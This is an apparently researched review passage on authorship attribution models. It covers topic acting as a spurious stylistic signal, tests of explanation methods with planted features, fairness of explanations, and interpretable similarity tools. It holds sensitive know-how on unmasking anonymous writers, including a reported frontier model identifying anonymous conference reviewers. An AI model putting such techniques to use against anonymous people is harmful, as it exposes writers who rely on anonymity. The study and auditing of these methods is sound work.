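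In other settings, being named is a benefit. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models who had written various quotations. The quoted authors differed in race and gender but were matched for fame by the number of Google results. The models credited White and male authors correctly more often. When asked about a quotation's context, the models sometimes left out the author, even when the prompt included the author's name, and they did so less often for White authors. A model that rarely names members of some group would do well in an audit of false accusations but badly in an audit of credit, so an auditor has to decide first whether being named helps or hurts.

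None of these audits identifies the feature responsible. When the Reddit classifier attributed a woman's comment to another woman, the cause could have been function words, the jargon of a forum both women use, or the fact that both wrote about pregnancy. Topic is a well-known confounder in authorship work, and a third of the classifier's main features were word sequences. The remedy depends on the cause. Removing topic words would help if the shared topic caused the error, but not if function words did, and a style-based model is supposed to use function words. Distance from the centre doesn't identify the feature either, because it only shows where an author lies among the embeddings.

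## Topic mistaken for style in author identification

Topic is the best-documented spurious signal in authorship models. Most people write repeatedly about the same few subjects, so many candidate authors have a topic word, such as "visa", that predicts them well but isn't part of their style. Testing often fails to reveal the problem because the test texts usually come from the same batch as the training texts.

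Zechner, in *Cross-Topic Author Identification*, measured the effect on old Swedish novels by treating each book as a separate topic. Zechner cut 481 books by 140 authors into pieces of 40,000 words and compared the pieces only by their rates of the ten most common words and punctuation marks. With 100 candidates, this method would find the right author 67% of the time if the known sample came from the same book as the questioned text, but only 20% of the time if it came from another book by the same author. These figures exclude August Strindberg, whose 64 works would have dominated the averages. Rates of parts of speech gave 53% and 17%. Some of the drop may come from authors changing over the years. Still, the ten features included commas and the Swedish for "and", which researchers favour because they are supposed to be independent of topic, and the result casts doubt on that assumption.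 The ten also included "he" and "I", whose rates depend on who a novel is about and who narrates it.

The drop can be much smaller. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) tested a newer model on 2,669 Reddit authors. The model ranked the true author in its top eight for 75% of texts under a random split, and for 68% when the test texts came from communities absent from that author's training data. Everyone in this test had posted in at least ten communities, so the training data were unusually varied. The model would probably do worse on someone who posts in only two forums.

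Topic alone can also identify people fairly well. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a style classifier identified the correct author for 53.2% of real abstracts, and for 31.0% of abstracts that a language model generated on the same topics without imitating anyone's style. Better data collection only partly solves the problem. *AuthBench* (2026), a large new benchmark, has correlations between language, genre and length that its makers could not remove.

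### Swapping the topics

A model can lose accuracy on new topics because it was following topic or because it never learned the author's style well. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) separates these causes by splitting the authors into two equal groups. In training, the model sees the first group only on one topic, such as politics, and the second only on another, such as society. In testing, the groups swap topics. The swap doesn't hurt a model that has learned style, but a model that has learned topic will attribute a politics article to someone whose training articles were about politics, and all of those people are in the wrong group. Choosing the wrong person from the author's own group therefore suggests that the model learned style poorly, while choosing someone from the other group suggests that it followed topic.

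The data were 508 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers on four topics. Each run used 12 of the writers, and the results are averages over 100 arrangements of writers and topics:

| Features | Correct | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Ratio of other-group to same-group errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General style measures (371) | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 1.4 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 1.4 |
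| Both of the above | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 1.4 |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 3.4 |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 3.7 |
| Word sequences, rarer words masked | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 1.9 |
| Masked word sequences, style measures and parts of speech | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| BERT, one language model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 4.9 |
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 1.2 |

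Altakrori and colleagues slightly overstate the effect of topic by attributing the other-group errors to it. Each writer has five colleagues in the same group and six in the other, so a model that ignored topic would still make about 1.2 other-group errors for every same-group error. The last column, calculated from their results, adjusts for this imbalance. It shows that the style measures and parts of speech depend very little on topic, while word sequences depend on it heavily. The style measures and word sequences have almost the same accuracy, 63.1% and 62.5%, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

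Masking replaces every character of the rarer words with an asterisk, which hides most topic words but keeps the sentence structure. For word sequences, it halved the other-group errors and did not change the same-group errors, as expected if the hidden words carried mostly topic information.

BERT, a neural language model from 2018, did badly. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that such models give words with similar meanings similar embeddings, which makes "color" and "colour" hard to tell apart even though the spelling is a clue to who the writer is. These models are old, and their scores don't show how well current ones would do, but the swap works with any model because it only rearranges the data. It requires writers who have all covered the same topics. Such writers can be found at newspapers but usually not in criminal cases.

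### Explaining attributions of medieval Latin

The swap shows how much a model relies on topic but not which features are responsible. In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of explanation that might help identify them. The explanations were meant for philologists and historians, who have little use for an attribution without reasons. The data came from research on the Epistle to Cangrande, a Latin letter that comments on Dante's *Paradiso* and may be by Dante. The researchers divided works by five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio, into 2,729 passages, mostly of ten sentences.

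They trained two models. One was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much like the toy model with "visa", and used 1,000 sequences of two or three characters. The other was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, in a version for Latin. Each model did three tasks:

| Task | Linear model, accuracy | RoBERTa, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the five authors | 98.9% | 97.8% |
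| Decide whether Dante wrote a passage | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Decide whether two passages share an author | 83.6% | 95.7% |

These figures would probably be lower for a newly discovered text. Setzu and colleagues assigned passages to training and test data at random, so neighbouring passages of the same work could end up in both sets, and a model could match them by subject. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of Romanian texts, avoids this by keeping all fragments of a work in the same set.

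Setzu and colleagues ranked the linear model's weights for the two-passage task, where each feature is the difference between the passages in their use of a character sequence. The largest weights in magnitude were −4.79 for "ae" and −3.98 for "ae" at the end of a word. So if one passage uses "ae" much more than the other, the model is more likely to judge that they have different authors. Medieval writers had begun to spell "ae" as "e", and some authors may have preferred one spelling. But a copyist or a modern editor may also have chosen it, in which case the model has partly learned to recognise editions. A philologist could check this, but would have no reason to without the ranking.

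To test the ranking, they set the weights to zero one at a time, largest first, without retraining. Performance collapsed after very few removals, much sooner than with a random order. This is some evidence that the ranking is informative, but not the proof they take it to be. The model starts from a constant of +2.29 in favour of "same author", and its largest weights all push towards "different author". Without those weights, it will put nearly every pair in the "same author" class, even if the remaining features hold plenty of information.

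The ranking was less helpful for single decisions. In four example pairs, many of the top features were missing, and the others had high or low scores regardless of whether the authors were the same. Because each of the 1,000 features contributes a little, a short list can easily mislead.

RoBERTa's weights can't be interpreted directly, so they trained a very simple second model, called a probe, to predict some property of a passage from RoBERTa's internal representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that property. Probes for particular part-of-speech sequences had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.90, and probes for rhythms of long and short syllables scored between 0.60 and 0.67. A probe that sorted passages into six groups by their use of function words scored 0.62. The probe for genre (letters versus other prose) scored 0.979.

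Setzu and colleagues treat the genre result as a warning that the model *may* be using genre as a shortcut. They are right to be cautious, because a probe shows only that genre information is present, not that the model uses it. The result could also follow from how authors and genres overlap in this dataset. Only Dante and Boccaccio appear in both genres, so a representation that encoded only author identity would still reveal the genre of everything the other three authors wrote. Repeating the probe on Dante and Boccaccio alone would better test whether the representation encodes genre itself.

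Finally, Setzu and colleagues looked up the training passages closest to a test passage. A factual is the closest passage with the label the model predicted, and a counterfactual is the closest with the other label. The test passage was a letter by Pier della Vigna about events in the Holy Land, and the task was to decide whether Dante wrote it. For both models, the factual was a letter by Boccaccio about a stay in Naples, and the counterfactual was a letter by Dante about his exile. All three letters mention politics, and della Vigna's and Boccaccio's both refer to religious orders, so the researchers again suspected that subject matter was influencing the models.

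This is only one test passage. For the linear model, the method also ignores the learned weights, because it measures distance between raw feature values. The Boccaccio letter may therefore resemble the test passage in ways that had no effect on the decision.

Setzu and colleagues concluded that the tools were still largely insufficient for scholars. The ranking shows too little of the model, probes can test only properties that someone thinks of and a program can extract, and readers have to work out for themselves how the similar examples are alike. They recommended combining the methods in a visual tool but doubted that even this would give a conclusive explanation. They did not run a trial with scholars, so the verdict is their own judgement.

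### Grammar plus a neural correction

Another approach is to base at least part of the model's score on readable features. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) turns a text into about 680 numbers in nine groups: letters, punctuation marks, emojis, parts of speech, pairs of parts of speech, word-form tags such as tense, grammatical relations, ten sentence constructions and 145 function words. Each number is a rate within its group, which the system then converts into the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a background collection. A score of 2 for question marks means the writer uses far more of them than most people in that collection.

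Comparing two texts by the cosine similarity of these scores is easy to explain but not very accurate. In a test across several genres, Gram2Vec had an equal error rate of 27.6%, compared with 15.5% for LUAR, one of the embedding models in the shortlist audit. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, tried to get both advantages. Their system starts from the Gram2Vec similarity $s$ of two texts, which lies between −1 and 1. A neural network then predicts how wrong $s$ is. In training, its target is

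$$r = y - s$$

where $y$ is 1 if the texts share an author and −1 if they don't. For a new pair, the system adds the predicted correction $\hat{r}$ to the similarity and compares the total, $s + \hat{r}$, with a threshold.

The table shows the results with LUAR as the neural part. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance:

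| Dataset | Gram2Vec alone | Gram2Vec plus correction | LUAR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pikabu comments (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The combined system is nearly as accurate as LUAR, and anyone can trace $s$ back to particular words and punctuation marks in the two texts. Nobody can do that with $\hat{r}$. To show how much of a decision is traceable, Zeng and colleagues calculate an "interpretability confidence", which for a same-author verdict is

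$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|\hat{r}|}$$

and for a different-author verdict has $1-s$ in place of $1+s$. On Reddit it averaged 0.65.

An interpretability confidence of roughly two thirds overstates how much of the decision comes from the grammatical features. The neural correction can't exceed 1 in size, so even a pair with a grammatical similarity of zero gets a confidence of at least 1/(1+1) = 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, two fan fiction passages had a Gram2Vec similarity of 0.20 and a correction of 0.82, for a total of 1.02 against a threshold of 0.5. The grammatical features alone would have given the wrong answer, "different authors", and the correction reversed it, yet the interpretability confidence was still 0.59.

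The displayed features can also mislead. For a same-author verdict, the system lists the unusual habits that the two texts share, which here included passive sentences and a lack of commas. Both habits are real and did raise the similarity, but a reader who sees only that list would think that grammar supported the verdict, when grammar counted against it over all the features. A fairer display would put the strongest differences next to the strongest similarities and print $s$ and $\hat{r}$ above them.

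Nothing prevents the correction from relying on topic. In the example above, one passage is about a voice connected to a mirror and the other is about keeping somebody "in the glass", so they may well come from the same story. The fan fiction training collection has 75,806 stories by 52,601 authors, so more than half of the authors have only one story. If the pairs include those authors, as they appear to, many same-author pairs come from a single story and share its plot and cast.

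The tests on unfamiliar kinds of text fit this suspicion. On fan fiction, the correction raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.87 when trained on fan fiction, but only to 0.71 when trained on Reddit. Genre differences could also cause this gap, so the obvious next experiment is to run the system on the topic confusion task.

Even the traceable part can reflect topic. In the paper's other example, Gram2Vec distinguished two stories partly by one writer's frequent use of adjectives before proper nouns, such as "vengeful Sith" and "fallen Master". That may be a personal habit, but it may also come from the subject, since *Star Wars* characters tend to have titles.

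### When is relying on topic unfair?

None of these studies compared error rates between groups of people. The *Guardian* experiment shows that using word sequences makes a model unreliable when topics change, which is a reason to distrust it regardless of who the writers are. The model is unfair only if the topic also occurs more often in one group's writing and the errors harm members of that group.

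Topic can also be good evidence. Setzu and colleagues note that experts on old texts routinely ask whether a candidate could have known about the events in a document or held its opinions. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the anonymous reviews it was given from a 2020 machine-learning conference, without a list of candidates. Paraphrasing a text with AI only partly protected its author, because clues in the content survived.

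An invented example helps to separate good evidence from a spurious correlation. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are migrants, that each of them mentions visas in 30% of their texts, and that everyone else does so in 1%. All 100 are equally likely to have written an anonymous text, and it mentions a visa. The probability that a particular migrant wrote it is then

$$\frac{0.30}{10 \times 0.30 + 90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.077$$

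compared with 0.01 before anyone read the text. The word is real evidence, and it makes each of the ten almost eight times as likely to be the author. It also leaves a 92% chance that any one of them is innocent.

If the training data contain visa texts by only one of the ten, a model may single out that person, who is no more likely to be the author than the other nine. Masking topic words or collecting more varied texts would fix this mistake. But the suspicion that falls on all ten in the first case comes from a correct calculation, and masking would remove it only by discarding evidence, which is the same dilemma as with a shared dialect. A suspect can rebut an expert's argument from content by pointing out that other people knew the same facts, but a learned weight on "visa" comes with no stated reason to rebut.

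### What masking leaves behind

Removing topic information does not remove information about group membership, because groups also differ in style, including in words unrelated to subject matter. Setzu and colleagues mention a native-language classifier that gives a large weight to "especial", a misspelling of "special" typical of Spanish speakers. In the Gram2Vec paper, Zeng and colleagues trace one writer's high score for superlatives to the word "wickedest", which probably reflects the collection's British origin.

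*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes POSNoise, a masking method that replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their parts of speech but keeps function words and punctuation. POSNoise would hide "especial" but not a missing "the" or an unexpected preposition, which are among the most common signs that someone is writing in a second language. The confusion between non-native speakers that the Reddit audit found could therefore persist even after thorough topic masking.

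Masking could make matters worse. Zechner suggests that a topic-independent method should look for traits that stay the same across subjects, such as dialect and the author's age, but these are also group traits. The same risk applies to training methods that discourage the use of topic. *AuthorMix* (2026), for instance, describes training a style model to treat texts by one author on different topics as similar, and texts by different authors on the same topic as different. This makes topic less useful to the model, but dialect remains useful whenever the authors in a pair speak different dialects. A developer could include more pairs of different authors who share a dialect, so that dialect alone does not distinguish them.

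An analyst reading a feature list can easily spot "visa" as a topic word, but a low rate of "the" looks like the kind of habit an authorship model is supposed to use. To judge it, the analyst needs to know how common the habit is among people with a similar background, which can be checked with Gram2Vec's scoring. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of words in the background collection, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 3% in a suspect's texts. The suspect's score is −3, which looks very distinctive. But if the average among learners with the same first language is 3.2%, with the same spread, the suspect's score relative to that group is −0.2, and the habit is almost no help in identifying which learner wrote the text.

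Zeng and colleagues already change the background in this way to control for genre, by comparing text messages only with other text messages. Doing the same for language background would require collecting enough writing by similar people and recording each writer's group. It would also require guessing an anonymous author's group, and a wrong guess would make a habit common in the author's actual group look like a personal one.

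## Tests with planted signals: when attribution finds a spurious feature

An analyst who explains away a low rate of "the" wastes effort if the model never relied on it. This is hard to check in a neural network because nobody knows in advance which words it used. Human opinion is a poor guide, since a model can reach the same answer as a person for different reasons. Researchers therefore plant a signal in the training data, make sure that the model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that this provides a known right answer, which human annotations of the important words can't. The models in these tests classified reviews, online comments or images, not authors.

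### Making the model use the signal

Planting a word is not enough, because the model may ignore it if other words predict the label just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by reassigning the labels at random. With two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted signal then has an expected accuracy of at most

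$$p^* = \max(r,\; 1-r)$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the old labels are pure noise and only the planted signal can help a model predict the label. A model that gets 97% of 1,000 test texts right must be using that signal, because guessing would almost never score that high.

The same method would work for authorship. A researcher could pool texts by two authors, assign them at random to groups A and B, and add "moreover" to every text in group A. A model that can sort new texts prepared the same way must be using the presence or absence of "moreover". Explanations for group B are harder to check, because the correct explanation is a missing word, which can't be highlighted in the text.

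Attribution also seems to be bad at finding clues that consist of something missing, such as a learner's omitted "the". *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used pairs of texts that differed only in an insertion or deletion of sentiment, and scored internal features of a language model instead of words. Attribution located the insertions fairly well, with an AUC of 0.792, but its AUC for the deletions was 0.520, barely better than chance.

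### Articles in beer reviews

For their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label. The model's accuracy was over 97%.

They then looked at its attention scores, the weights a network gives to words when it combines them into one representation of the text. People often treat these weights as measures of importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%, when it should have been close to 100%.

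In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review were informative, and those in the other half were decoys. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. A single training run could have produced a near-perfect explanation or a useless one, with the same model accuracy in either case.

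The network reads the whole review in both directions before it assigns attention, so its representation of "beer" may already include the fact that "the" came before it. This could explain part of the result, because the attention may have gone to where that information was stored. But a reader who sees "beer" highlighted still can't tell that the preceding "the" mattered.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text using only those words. In the simple version, these models did very well, selecting almost exactly the articles in all but one setting. With decoys, they missed some informative articles and selected useless ones instead. This design guarantees that the classifier saw only the selected words, but not that it used all of them.

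Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and Shapley values only on images, so these failures don't directly count against either method. The Shapley-based method SHAP did best in the image tests. On average, it put 69% of its attribution on the planted region, which covered 40% of the image.

### Which method finds the planted word?

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared several standard attribution methods on text. They took real datasets and added 20% more examples, in which invented symbols determined the label. In the simplest case, one symbol determined it. In the others, two symbols did, either because one counted only if the other was present or because their order mattered. For the two-symbol cases, they also inserted one of the symbols into some of the real texts without changing the labels, so that neither symbol alone predicted the label.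 Models trained on this mixture correctly classified at least 99.7% of texts with planted symbols, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one percentage point, so these models had learned the real task as well as the shortcut.

The table shows the share of planted symbols that each method ranked first, or in the top two when a pair was planted. The ranges cover two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Integrated gradients averages the slope at many points between a blank text and the real one, to avoid the flat spots that cause problems for gradient times input. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME come from one of the better settings for each.

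| Method | BERT, one symbol | BERT, two symbols | LSTM, one symbol | LSTM, two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was best in every test. The plain size of the gradient, which other researchers had dismissed as too crude, was nearly perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM. It also has no sign, so it can't show which candidate a word favours. A score of about 0.5 for a pair usually means that the method found one symbol but ranked the other far down the list. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader of the LSTM's explanations would have had to go through 13 to 26 words, on average, to find both.

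Running several methods and trusting the consensus doesn't help much either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the methods agreed strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of removing or boosting a feature. A better precaution is the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend. The developer first trains a model that has to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen method finds it. Because the results depend so much on the type of network, an authorship system would need its own dry run.

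Even a method that passes may do worse on real data. The invented symbols decided the label every time, whereas "visa" only makes one author more likely and is used alongside hundreds of other clues. Bastings and colleagues also tested only shortcuts made of words, because highlighting is well suited to showing those. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and much of what an authorship model is supposed to use is grammatical.

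### Signals that nobody suspects

In all of these tests the researchers knew what to look for. An analyst who already suspects "visa" can pick out the texts that contain it and check its attribution scores. Without that suspicion, the analyst will read explanations for whatever texts are at hand and may miss the word. If 2 texts out of 100 contain it and the analyst reads the explanations of 20 chosen at random, the chance of missing both is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or 64%.

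Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The attribution maps marked the tag and the stripes when they knew the signal and used images that contained it, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

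The maps also marked the tag in models that didn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 in spurious models and 0.76 in normal ones, so it didn't help tell them apart. The difference was clearer for the hand X-rays, where integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.67 in spurious models and 0.46 in normal ones.

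They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group had a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. These are the median ratings of the spurious model:

| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
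| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the model, but a rating of 3 is neutral, and only the group that was warned and shown concept scores rated the model unfavorably. TCAV tests concepts that the user chooses beforehand, so it depends even more on the user suspecting the right concept.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reported slightly more encouraging results from an earlier study with 54 people. With three kinds of attribution map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on a spurious background, and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal one. Most people noticed that the maps for the spurious model highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly (1, 2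 and 1), mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. An investigator can't check predictions this way, because the true author is unknown.

It's unclear how much of this applies to text. Highlighted words are easier to interpret than patches of an X-ray, and someone who sees "visa" at the top of a list may become suspicious without a warning. A word like "visa" is roughly comparable to the tag. A preference for short sentences is more like the blur, because it is spread over the whole text and can't be highlighted in one place. Looking at the wrong examples is the same problem for texts as for images.

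One response is to have a language model propose suspicious patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one read unlabelled training texts and write each pattern as a small program that returns true or false. Their system keeps the patterns that predict a label, edits them out of real texts while trying to preserve the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. They tested it on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither used a pattern that multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the training data, so a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it.

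On a collection of online comments, the same procedure found words for six of eight demographic groups without any demographic labels, but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava warn that the procedure can't find topic or style bias, because those can't be written as true-or-false programs. This is a serious gap for authorship models, although a rule such as "contains 'visa'" or "has more than two commas per sentence" could still be written that way.

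### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names, a more realistic signal than invented symbols. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which a "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" one only in negative reviews. Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72 of them, was enough to cut accuracy by 33 percentage points when the name contradicted the review. When names appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the sentiment just 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points. Mentions of visas in a handful of an author's training texts could plausibly have a similar effect.

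To find where this happened inside the network, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with an ordinary name, then copied the internal values of one component at a time from one run into the other. The output changed most when they swapped the values of a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads copy information from some words to another position in the text. Early layers retrieved what the model had learned about the name, and these heads carried it to the position where the model produces its answer. Copying only this pathway's values from the "bad" actor's run reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews, so the pathway is a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

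Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), gives word $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{h \in H} a_{h,i}\, d_{h,i}$$

where $H$ is the set of heads that push the output strongly towards one label, $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the word, and $d_{h,i}$ is how far the information copied from that word would favour one label over the other. A word scores highly only if a head both attends to it and gets label information from it.

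Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well the scores separated planted names from random ones. HTA and LIME ranked planted names higher about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also takes one pass through the network, compared with a thousand or more for LIME. In a review that ended with the rating "4/10", the highest score went to "10" under HTA and to "vampire" under LIME.

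They then switched off the heads they had identified, without retraining:

| Review | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "bad" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "good" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The correction reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and performance on ordinary reviews barely dropped. This is impressive for such a simple correction, but the remaining loss was uneven. Positive reviews that named the "bad" actor lost less than 1 point after the correction, while negative reviews that named the "good" actor still lost 11. If the two names stood for two groups of writers, the correction would have nearly solved the problem for one group and left a substantial part of it for the other.

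The evidence covers one kind of shortcut in one small, old model. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off. They also note that HTA may give a high score to a full stop at the end of a sentence because the network stores the sentence's meaning there. In an authorship model, the heads that respond to "visa" might also respond to real habits of style, in which case switching them off would also remove legitimate evidence of authorship.

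### Worse explanations for some groups

Attribution can also work better for some people than for others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of this problem, trace part of it to unbalanced training data. If a group contributes few texts, the model has little to learn from in that region of the data, and its behaviour there may be erratic. LIME's straight line then fits badly and its scores vary more from run to run. (They also discuss explanations that go out of date as the data change.)

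Too little data isn't the only cause. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models. Two of their three datasets had equal numbers of male and female sentences, in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". All six methods could show significant differences between male and female sentences in faithfulness and in how much the scores changed when the input changed slightly. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data, so Dhaini and colleagues mainly blame the explanation methods. A significant difference can still be small, and results for gendered pronouns may not apply to dialect or native language.

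Correcting an authorship model's decisions case by case can itself be unfair. If explanations are less faithful for non-native speakers, an analyst is more likely to miss the model's reliance on a spurious feature in their cases than in native speakers' cases.

### When two words share the credit

The other failure Popoola and Sheppard describe involves proxies. Shapley values can divide the credit between a protected trait and its proxies according to how they correlate, regardless of which ones the model used. For example, two perfectly correlated words can share the credit even if the model used only one of them.

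Suppose that half of the texts in a collection contain both "Polish" and "visa", and the other half contain neither. A model outputs 1 if a text contains "Polish" and 0 if not, and ignores "visa". To calculate Shapley values, one needs the model's output when only some of the words are known. The review uses the average output over all texts that match on the known words:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,]$$

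Take a text with both words. If neither is known, the average output is 0.5. If "visa" is known, it is 1, because every text with "visa" also contains "Polish". Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_{\text{visa}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

and "Polish" gets 0.25 as well. A word that the model ignores has taken half of the credit. With ten such words instead of two, each would get 0.05, and a harmless function word with a score of 0.1 would outrank them all.

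Some tools instead fill in the unknown words as if they were independent. Knowing "visa" then says nothing about "Polish", so "visa" correctly gets 0 and "Polish" gets 0.5. But training can't tell two words apart if they always occur together, and it might just as well have produced a model that uses only "visa", or half of each:

| What the model uses | Matching texts: "Polish" / "visa" | Independent words: "Polish" / "visa" | Output after deleting "Polish" |
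|---|---|---|---|
| "Polish" only | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 |
| "visa" only | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 |

All three models give the same output for every text in the collection, so scores based on matching texts can't distinguish them. Scores based on independent words can, but for the model that uses only "visa", they give no weight to nationality words. An auditor looking for those words would pass the model, even though it perfectly separates the texts that mention "Polish" from the rest.

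Adding up the scores of words that nearly always occur together avoids this, because the total is 0.5 in every case. The total indicates how much the pair matters, but not which word the model uses. To find out which, the auditor has to break the correlation, for example by deleting "Polish" from a text and leaving "visa" in. A real network may behave unpredictably on such a text, because its training texts never contained one word without the other.

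## IXAM: exploring an authorship model's reasons interactively

Embedding models add a further difficulty, because their decisions depend on the distance between two texts. A word in the questioned text matters only through its relation to the words in the candidate's text. Suppose, to simplify, that a text's embedding is the sum of its words' embeddings, with $u_i$ for the words of the questioned text and $v_j$ for those of the candidate's. Before any scaling, the similarity is then

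$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot v_j$$

so the contributions belong to *pairs* of words. One can still add up all the pairs that contain "visa" and call the total its score. But the score changes with every candidate, and it doesn't show whether "visa" matched "visa", "passport" or something unrelated to migration. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, therefore argue that similarity models need methods that score pairs.

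*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to show how much each pair of words, one from each text, contributes to the similarity between two texts. The result is a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other, and the entries add up to the similarity. In one example, the table correctly links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

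These tables are hard to summarize. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the largest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. At least 78% of the entries had to be included to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. Two 300-word texts would produce a table of 90,000 entries. The exact version of the method also requires retraining the model, and the tests used models that compare meaning rather than authorship.

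### From a map to highlighted text

IXAM (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that does not use word scores. It is based on the idea that a model places similar styles in the same region of its embedding space, so describing that region should help to explain the model's decision. Each case has a mystery author and three candidates, and the user can choose the embedding model.

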